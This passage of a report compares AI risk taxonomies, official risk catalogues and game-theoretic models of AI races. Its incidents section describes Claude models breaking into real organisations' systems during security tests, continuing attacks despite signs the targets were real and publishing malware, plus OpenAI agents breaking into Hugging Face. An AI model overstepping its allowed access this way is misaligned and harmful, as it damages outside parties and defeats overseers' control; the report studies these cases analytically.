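| Intent | Does anyone mean the harm? | Intentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the harm come from AI that succeeds or AI that fails? | Succeeds | Succeeds, or variable | Variable |
| Entity | Do humans or AI systems cause it? | Humans | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | Is there one agent or several? | One | Several | Variable |
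| Linearity | Does one step lead to the next, or are there feedback loops and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spill over to others? | Stays | Stays | Spills over |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or an effect of an earlier effect? | Direct | Direct, or variable | Indirect |

Chin links the answers to remedies, so classifying a new risk also identifies measures against it. Chin recommends stronger model security and checks on customers' identities for intentional harms, and clearer accountability and analysis of past failures for unintentional ones. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends methods that examine a whole system instead of its separate parts. The paper also maps the steps by which each risk could lead to harm.

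Some of the ratings are doubtful. For gradual loss of control, Chin's discussion and summary table give different ratings on two dimensions, so two cells in the table above have two answers. More seriously, Chin rates the harm from biological weapons as confined to those involved, although anyone could catch a released disease. Chin also notes that AI surveillance by an authoritarian government has a similar profile to a CBRN attack, because both are capable misuse. But checking the customer's identity does not help when the customer is the government. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

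### Sudden or gradual?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts existential catastrophes by how they unfold. A *decisive* catastrophe is a single abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that aims to make paperclips and eliminates humans because they might switch it off. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

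To illustrate the accumulative kind, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. None of this would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments struggle with crises at home.

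One way to classify a scenario is by where the disruption starts, how it spreads and how it grows. In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligent system starts the disruption, reaches nearly everything and becomes steadily harder to stop. In an accumulative catastrophe, several AI systems each damage part of society, and the damage spreads along particular connections and builds up over time.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes matters because their remedies differ. For decisive catastrophes, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative ones, Kasirzadeh recommends many oversight bodies, each watching its own sector and sharing what it finds, much as financial regulators track risks to the banking system. Kasirzadeh wants both, but does not work out how much accumulated damage is too much, so the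 oversight bodies would not yet know when to issue a warning.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the global spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and daily life largely recovered.

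The two definitions also leave out some risks. The production web grows too gradually to be decisive, and on a strict reading it is not accumulative either, because no triggering event brings about a collapse. The same is true of Dafoe's value erosion.

### One set of incidents, six schemes

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each test gave a model a fictional target to break into and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The most serious effect Anthropic reported in July was a model's access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. Another model published malicious software, which 15 outside systems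 installed in about an hour.

This harm was not societal in scale. Strictly, Critch and Russell's tree covers only larger harms, and Kasirzadeh's distinction covers only existential catastrophes. The incidents are still a good test of the schemes, because a similar failure in a more powerful system could do far more damage, and because Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence about their causes.

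| Scheme | Where the incidents belong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with a structural cause | More reliable systems; rules that bind all developers |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organisational risk, rogue AI, or both | Audits and layers of defence; research on control |
| Critch and Russell | Type 2 or Type 4, if the harm had been larger | Professional standards and limits on impact; outside audits |
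| Slattery and colleagues | Human and AI causes together, before deployment | None directly, but a prompt to check risks before release |
| Kasirzadeh | Neither kind, but possibly one of many small disruptions | Shared monitoring of incidents |
| Chin | Unintentional, one agent, spills over to outsiders | Failure analysis and clearer accountability |

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it judged them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, arguing that the models had wrongly, but perhaps reasonably, taken the real systems for part of the exercise. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, an operational failure of this kind is an organisational risk.

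By September, Anthropic had examined the records more closely, found a fourth incident, from January, and published the results as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of its run and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. These findings put the incidents somewhat closer to the rogue AI class, though still far from an AI that seeks power.

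The reclassification affects what a developer should do. Anthropic believes that a properly sealed test environment would have prevented all four incidents. But sealing the environment would not make a model less reckless, and recklessness could cause harm wherever a model has legitimate access to the internet. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. A developer that had stopped at the July explanation might have fixed the test environment and left the models as they were.

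There is also some evidence for a structural cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Anthropic suspects that flawed tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, contributed to the incidents. The company also wants governments and companies to agree on a pace for AI development, to guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". If competition did set the pace, replacing one careless engineer would have changed little. But this evidence doesn't prove that competition caused the break-ins, and a company might well prefer an explanation that spreads the blame across its industry.

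In Critch and Russell's tree, how the incidents are classified depends on what counts as "the technology". If it is the security test, nobody expected it to affect the outside world, and the incidents resemble a laboratory leak, one of the examples of Type 2. If it is the model, Anthropic expected a major impact and a substantial risk but intended no harm, which leads to Type 4, wilful indifference. That label is odd because the company was testing its model for this danger.

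Chin rates cyberattacks on the assumption that someone intends the harm, so the ratings fit these incidents badly. Checking the customer's identity would have achieved nothing, because the developer was running its own models. Slattery and colleagues' classification by timing is more helpful. The break-ins happened in tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model, and only 13 percent of the coded entries belong to that stage.

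### Can a list be both complete and useful?

Critch and Russell's mock scheme sorts risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. It puts the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the Tokyo subway attack of 20 March 1995 in the same non-prime class. The scheme's two classes never overlap, but they don't help a regulator, because the date has no bearing on how to prevent a market crash or a poisoning.

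It is easy to make a classification cover every risk, either by sorting the risks with a yes-or-no question or by adding a class for whatever remains. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case their other five types miss something. When Slattery and colleagues coded entries by who or what caused the risk, they put 21 percent under "Other".

Every harm fits somewhere in the tree, but the tree does not show which harms are possible. Asking whether one group is accountable may prompt people to think about harms without a culprit, but Critch and Russell still had to imagine the production web themselves.

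The schemes that lead most directly to action usually have overlapping categories. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, lists twelve political risks from AI to help policymakers set priorities, and states that they overlap and reinforce one another. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to combine their categories of misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Overlap is hard to avoid because remedies act on causes, and most disasters have several. Assigning the 2026 incidents to a single class would have meant ignoring either the misconfiguration or the recklessness.

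Overlap between risks on a list can lead to double counting. It also makes it risky to divide the work among separate agencies, because each may assume that another is dealing with a shared problem. Kasirzadeh describes a related "risk fragmentation problem", in which dangers can build up unnoticed because social and catastrophic risks are handled under separate frameworks.

Critch and Russell's tree does fairly well at pointing to neglected risks, which is their own test of usefulness. Multi-agent risks, which come from interactions among several AI systems, are the MIT subdomain closest to the harms of Type 1. Only 7 percent of the frameworks Slattery and colleagues reviewed include them, whereas the tree's first question requires users to consider harms without a single culprit.

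## What do official catalogues include and leave out?

Governments and international bodies have also sponsored catalogues, which diplomats and regulators are more likely to act on than a researcher's list. These official catalogues cover crime, cyberattacks and loss of control in detail, but contain much less about war or about governments that use AI against their own citizens. States may be leaving out the risks that they themselves pose.

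### Four official lists

The *International AI Safety Report* began with a request from world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government commissioned the second edition, which appeared on 3 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute for sustainable development. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

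The report deals with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It has eight risk chapters in three categories:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- **Malfunctions:** reliability problems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

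The first edition, from January 2025, also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The team narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a new United Nations panel with a broader remit.

That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), has 40 members and published a preliminary report in July. It covers benefits as well as risks, in seven domains:

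- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The European Union's list has legal force. The AI Act defines a systemic risk by three conditions, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes in full. The risk must be specific to the most powerful capabilities of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely along the value chain, roughly the succession of companies that build on a model.

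Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, harm to democratic processes, help with weapons or cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. A 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, shortens the list to four risks that every signatory must assess. These are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks in their own models.

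"Systemic" means different things in EU law and in the report by Bengio and colleagues. In the report, it refers to the effects of widespread deployment, such as job losses. A model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon poses a systemic risk under EU law, but the report classes this risk as malicious use.

The newest list comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led a group that included staff of Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba as well as foreign researchers. They name five areas of risk and judge how serious each is at present:

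| Area | Examples | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Fraud, cyberattacks, access to dangerous knowledge | Substantial, with incidents rising fast |
| Information integrity | Deepfakes and false content | Substantial and spreading |
| Critical systems | AI failures in hospitals, finance or energy | Increasing |
| Social cognition and structure | Jobs, education, independent judgement | Limited, but accumulating |
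| Catastrophic and existential | Loss of control, deception, self-replication | Just emerging, but potentially severe |

Qiao and colleagues consider the first three areas the most pressing today, but they set priorities for action by situation rather than by area, using two criteria. *Urgency* depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. *Potential consequences* depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it. A fast-spreading scam with local effects needs a quick response, while gradual changes in employment need long-term monitoring. For dangers that are both urgent and hard to reverse, they want tests before deployment and a way to shut the system down afterwards. They set no numerical thresholds.

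All four lists include cyberattacks and loss of control. Official opinion on loss of control shifted within a year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced the panel's analysis of the break-in. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find its uncertainty about one reassuring.

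The official lists, like the researchers' lists, are not fully independent of one another. Bengio and at least two other members of the UN panel worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, with Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf serving as senior advisers.

### Governments as a source of risk

The UN panel comes closest to naming the risks that Dafoe called reinforced or robust totalitarianism. Its members warn that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". As evidence of concentration, they report that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15 percent. They also say that AI surveillance lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations and control them more closely.

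The panel also describes a less obvious route to political influence. AI models are trained on published text, so a government that controls its country's media may also affect the models' answers. The panel cites a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. This correlation doesn't show that any government set out to influence the models, but the panel thinks states now have a stronger incentive to try.

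Its members also warn of an AI "race to the bottom" caused by pure competition "between corporations and countries", and suggest that shared international standards could help avoid it.

Bengio and colleagues discuss states mostly as attackers. Their chapter on cyberattacks cites AI companies' findings that state-linked groups use AI to study known software flaws, evade detection and write hacking tools. None of their eight chapters is about authoritarian rule or the concentration of power, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that the edition reviews effects on concentration of power. He also lists effects on labour markets and human autonomy, which both have chapters.

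Their summary lists competition as an obstacle to managing risks, since the pace of development can push developers to put speed first. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition, credited that edition with highlighting competitive pressure as well. Listing this risk factor under risk management is reasonable, but it presents the race as a problem for companies' risk managers, when part of the pressure may come from rivalry between governments.

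Elsewhere in the AI Act, EU lawmakers dealt with some government abuses by banning social scoring and restricting police use of live facial recognition. Recital 110 lists harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights among systemic risks but doesn't specify who might cause it. None of the four risks in the Code of Practice is specifically about governments.

The definitions of the five areas in the World Internet Conference's list do not mention surveillance or authoritarian rule. The structural area includes the distribution of economic benefits, but not of political power. Governments appear mainly as managers of risk, and Qiao and colleagues assess how well 24 of them are prepared. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, as Qiao and colleagues summarise it, divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications, and knock-on effects. These categories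 could include abuses by governments, but do not highlight them.

### War and military AI

Official catalogues leave out war more consistently than authoritarian rule. The UN panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons. Qiao and colleagues call military AI an important part of AI safety governance, but leave it out because of their report's "research focus". The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Bengio and colleagues include no chapter on war.

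These exclusions affect chemical and biological risks as well as autonomous weapons. The UN panel considers chemical and biological risks outside its mandate where they concern the military. It can still study the use of such weapons by non-state actors such as terrorists, which it names as a gap in the evidence.

Some causes of war involve no military AI. For example, a country might start a preventive war because civilian AI was helping a rival's economy pull ahead. An expert on autonomous weapons might overlook this danger because no such weapon caused it, and an expert on civilian AI might overlook it because the harm is a war.

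### An academic comparison

Uuk and colleagues show how a list can differ when no government sponsors it. They started from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and searched three academic databases. They selected 86 of 1,781 documents, and in those 86 they found 50 sources of risk and 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

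The *power* category covers the concentration of military, economic or political power in the hands of whoever controls AI. *Security* includes cyber warfare, arms races and geopolitical instability. *Warfare* covers AI making nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons more effective or more prone to failure. The table below compares how the catalogues treat these subjects, and includes loss of control for contrast.

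| Risk | Bengio and colleagues | UN panel | EU definition and examples | Qiao and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and military AI | No chapter | Outside the mandate | Purely military AI is outside the Act | Outside the chosen scope | Warfare; security |
| Authoritarian rule | No chapter | "Authoritarian capture"; surveillance by governments | Only as harm to democracy and rights | Not in the five definitions | Power; democracy; fundamental rights |
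| Concentration of power | In a foreword, but no chapter | Discussed in several domains | Not named | Only economic benefits | Power |
| AI race | An obstacle to risk management | A "race to the bottom" | Not named | Not in the five definitions | Arms races, under security |
| Loss of control | A chapter | Under security | Named | Under catastrophic risks | Control |

The comparison has limits. Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible, and they listed the categories alphabetically, not by severity. Their search terms included "existential risk" and "catastrophic harm", which tend to find papers about extreme dangers. An arms race between states is also probably not "specific to" the capabilities of a model, as the EU definition requires. A regulator could reasonably accept the definition and reject some of the categories.

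Even so, the comparison rules out the possibility that the *International AI Safety Report* omits these risks because its writers had never thought of them. Carina Prunkl, who co-wrote the 13 categories, later became a lead writer of the 2026 report. Two of her co-authors, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco, joined its writing group.

### Why are some risks missing?

Official catalogues include some risks that come from states, such as state-backed hacking. The catalogue from the UN panel, which answers to the General Assembly, discusses authoritarian rule more openly than the other three. The clearest omission is conflict between states. The catalogues also tend to avoid naming particular governments.

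The UN panel does not address military AI because its **mandate** is limited to the "non-military domain". In a General Assembly draft from June 2025, those words described only an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The next draft applied them to the resolution that would set up the panel, and the draft of 17 July applied them to everything the panel would do. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the final text, keeps this limit, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August. The drafts do not show which states wanted the change, or why. But states wrote the mandate, so it is hardly an innocent explanation for leaving out a risk that states pose.

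A mandate explains much less about the contents of the other reports. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over their report's content. They say that the government-nominated experts gave only technical feedback, although IISD reports that those experts also help shape the report's scope. Qiao and colleagues mention no outside rule that kept them from examining military AI.

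**The need for consensus** probably affects wording more than choice of subject. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and need not endorse every point. They include citizens of the United States, China and Russia, and they still agreed to warn about authoritarian capture, though without naming any government. The panel also describes robocalls in the cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" without naming Joe Biden, and it identifies the annulled election it discusses as Romania's only in a footnote.

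The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar case. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of an intrusion. The safety report cites the figures but mentions only "one AI developer" and "a threat actor". It may omit China for diplomatic reasons, but it also omits Anthropic's name, so leaving out names may simply be its usual style.

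In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects more broadly to neutral language, arguing that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and that policies based on the report will do the same. This criticism fits the definition better than the report as a whole. Elsewhere the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, in a passage Salvaggio calls sensible, and it complains that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

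Weak evidence alone is a poor explanation for why the catalogues omit some risks, because they include others with little direct evidence. Bengio and colleagues gave loss of control a chapter even though they judged that current systems aren't capable of it, and they accept theoretical analysis and modelling as evidence. The UN panel reports an economic scenario, unlike anything yet observed, in which automating more than about 80 percent of tasks pushes labour's share of income from around 60 percent towards zero.

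A better explanation may be that some risks are easier to test than others. Researchers can put a model in a simulated office and see whether it deceives people, but no laboratory can test whether a government will attack a rival that is pulling ahead. Public records have a similar bias. Qiao and colleagues rely partly on a database of media reports, in which AI incidents and hazards rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. They caution that such counts depend on news coverage as well as harm. Secret surveillance may also go unreported because the people being watched don't know about it, whereas victims of fraud often know they have lost money.

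A more charitable explanation is division of labour, and some evidence supports it. Bengio and colleagues expressly leave broader social effects to assessments such as the UN panel's. Before it created that panel, the General Assembly had taken up military AI in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which came through its disarmament committee. So the UN does address military AI, though not in its main scientific assessment. This arrangement works only if someone also studies the risks that fall between the military and scientific work, such as a war over a lead in civilian AI.

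Mandate and division of labour explain fairly well why military AI is absent, but not why the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers had more freedom than the UN panel, has no chapter on authoritarian rule. The most likely reason is that the report focuses on the capabilities of AI systems, which leaves little room for risks that depend on who controls a model. Amodei's later list of risks to test for also leaves little room for them.

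### What does an omission change?

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must always assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It might also have to consider whether the model could help a government identify and silence its critics, but only if its own search for further risks identifies this as a threat to fundamental rights. The developer has little reason to search hard for that risk if the government is a large customer.

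The omission of military AI limits what diplomats discuss at the UN. The panel's reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the same resolution confines the Dialogue to non-military matters. The next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*. Delegates there could agree on common tests for commercial AI agents while armies adopted similar agents without them.

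The UN panel may study an AI agent's escape from a company's test, but a military response to the escape would be outside its mandate. This boundary is already hard to maintain. In its analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. A government that found foreign AI agents in its power grid would not immediately know whether they had escaped from a company's test or come from a hostile army.

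Omissions can also make a country look safer than it is. Qiao and colleagues define readiness as how well prepared a country is to address the risks of frontier AI, judged by its laws, institutions, standards and similar arrangements. They found most of the 24 countries stronger in institutions than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Because the report excludes military AI, a country could do well even if its armed forces used the technology recklessly.

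An incomplete list can also distort a government's choice of policy. The MIRI team's ratings suggest that a government that considers only terrorism could end up with a higher risk of war. If its list also leaves out the risk of authoritarian rule, it may put all advanced AI under one national agency without asking who could remove the agency's leaders.

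## How does a race to build AI raise the other risks?

A race to build AI may raise more of the other risks than any other single condition does, yet most official catalogues mention it briefly or not at all. A race discourages caution because caution takes time. A company with no close rival loses about three months of income from a new model if it spends three extra months testing it, but a company racing for a very large prize could lose the prize to a rival in that time.

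Developers in a race are tempted to skip steps that take time and money, such as testing a model, guarding it against thieves and letting a legislature debate who should control it. A race can therefore be a common cause of several risks, making accidents, misuse and a seizure of power more likely at once. A government that deals with only one of these risks leaves the pressure to move fast in place. If it requires three months of testing, for example, a company might make up the time by spending less on security.

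### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race puts pressure on teams to cut precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed *capability*, c, and chooses a *safety level*, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

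Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth almost s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as

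(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the laggard. To win, the laggard would have to drop its own safety level below 0.2, and winning would then be worth slightly less than losing, so it stays behind. If enmity is 1 and the lead is the same, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

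At enmity 0.5, both teams would do better if the leader chose total safety and the laggard agreed not to overtake. The leader's expected value would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the laggard could then win by dropping its safety to just below 0.8, which would raise its expected value to nearly 0.8. The laggard would be tempted to break the agreement, so the teams would need a way to enforce it.

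### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also model races in which teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. Risk falls as μ rises in every version of the model.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the higher chance of winning is worth es × ε/μ. But its AI is also less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

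Safety falls as the number of teams grows. A team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it gives up little by planning to be reckless if it wins. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

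| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities made the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, but a team without that information has to choose a safety level that suits the average case. But when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

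The result about information depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where d is its lead in performance and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, and 98 percent of the time if m is 20.

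When luck is taken into account, it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Rivals compete less if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. So whether AI companies should be open about their progress depends partly on how much a small lead matters, which is hard to know in advance.

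Ignorance of a rival's progress has made at least one race worse. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they did not know how close Germany was to building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

### When the laggard is the danger

In the original model, a narrower lead never makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a more complicated answer because in their model a state can choose to deploy a technology now or wait until it has learned how to reduce the risks.

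If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard will gamble on a technology it does not yet understand. Catching up then reduces the danger to both sides, because the laggard no longer has to gamble to have a chance. An outside government that wanted to make a race safer would have to know which of these situations applied.

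Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can lead states to take more risk, which offsets some or all of its benefit. Suppose a state can deploy an old weapon with a 2 percent risk of disaster or a new one with a 20 percent risk, which it considers too high. If researchers cut the new weapon's risk to 10 percent and the state then decides to deploy it, the risk the state takes rises from 2 to 10 percent. This effect, called risk compensation, matters when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies. If they would deploy the new weapon anyway, making it safer reduces the risk.

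None of these models estimates the real chance of an AI disaster. The 80 percent figure describes two imaginary teams with a lead of 0.2. The models also assume that making AI safer slows its development, so they cannot be evidence that it does. They are useful for working out which conditions matter if it does. Their clearest shared result is that more hostile rivals run larger risks, which holds in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Stafford and colleagues' model.

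### From a race to other disasters

A model with only one kind of disaster leaves out how a race leads to different kinds. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three causal chains, each passing through at least one other risk on their list.

A race can raise the risk of **misuse**. A company in a hurry may spend less on information security, and if one of its AI systems leaks as a result, people with malicious aims are more likely to get hold of it. This can happen even if the company doesn't know those people exist.

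In another scenario, the race leads to **loss of control** through a feedback loop. Researchers at a company with a poor safety culture mistake general improvements in their AI for progress on safety. These improvements speed up development, which leaves less time to learn how to control the new systems. Faster development also puts more pressure on rivals, so they put less effort into control as well. Eventually someone releases a very powerful system that nobody can control.

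In the last chain, **military** competition produces AI weapons that are more powerful and more autonomous. These weapons would make a loss of control much deadlier, even if they did not make it more frequent.

Hendrycks and colleagues also explain why a sane leader might accept such a danger. A general might believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that refusing carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If the general equates losing control with extinction, the gamble looks sensible unless defeat seems less than about a tenth as bad, because defeat is about ten times as likely. But if both sides reason this way, both live with the danger and neither gains much of an advantage.

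The numbers are invented, but Hendrycks and colleagues also give examples from industry. Under pressure from imports, Ford developed the Pinto in only 25 months, with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. To compete with Airbus, Boeing rushed out an updated airliner with inadequate testing and pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. In a 2023 internal email about AI, a Microsoft executive wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems the company could fix later.

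These cases show that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, which makes the first step of each chain believable. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for their bad outcomes, so they do not show how often this happens. The later steps have less support. Each chain could also stop at several points. For instance, a leaked model may never reach anyone who wants to use it for an attack, and a company may notice in time that its safety research is not about safety. But stopping one chain does not stop the others while the race goes on.

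### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

People who want their country to race often accept that racing is dangerous, but think that losing would be worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions behind the case for a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks): that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if both are true, a race threatens the security of every state that takes part, including the winner.

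- **War.** If one state's superintelligence would leave its rivals defenceless, they have a reason to attack the project before it is finished.
- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat any army would also be the worst possible AI to lose control of. And only a very sudden leap in capability would give one state a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap leaves little time to develop methods of control.
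- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their own fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project built quickly and in secret would also escape public debate. The United States might therefore lose its democracy by winning a race meant to defend democracy.

A supporter of racing could accept all this and still say that nobody can afford to stop first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task.) They reject this description, and so do Katzke and Futerman, who think the situation is a trust dilemma. In that game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.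 The two papers illustrate the games with these payoffs:

| What a state receives if | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| it races alone | 4 | 2 |
| it holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| both race | 2 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, a state's choice depends on the probability p that it thinks the other state will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. On these payoffs, holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, which requires very little trust.

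But the required trust depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If that prize were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to think its rival was at least 50% likely to hold back before holding back itself. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. So the disagreement is about whether a state that reaches superintelligence alone would be better or worse off than in a world where nobody builds it. Katzke and Futerman say it would be worse off because of the three dangers, but someone who thinks those dangers are small will disagree.

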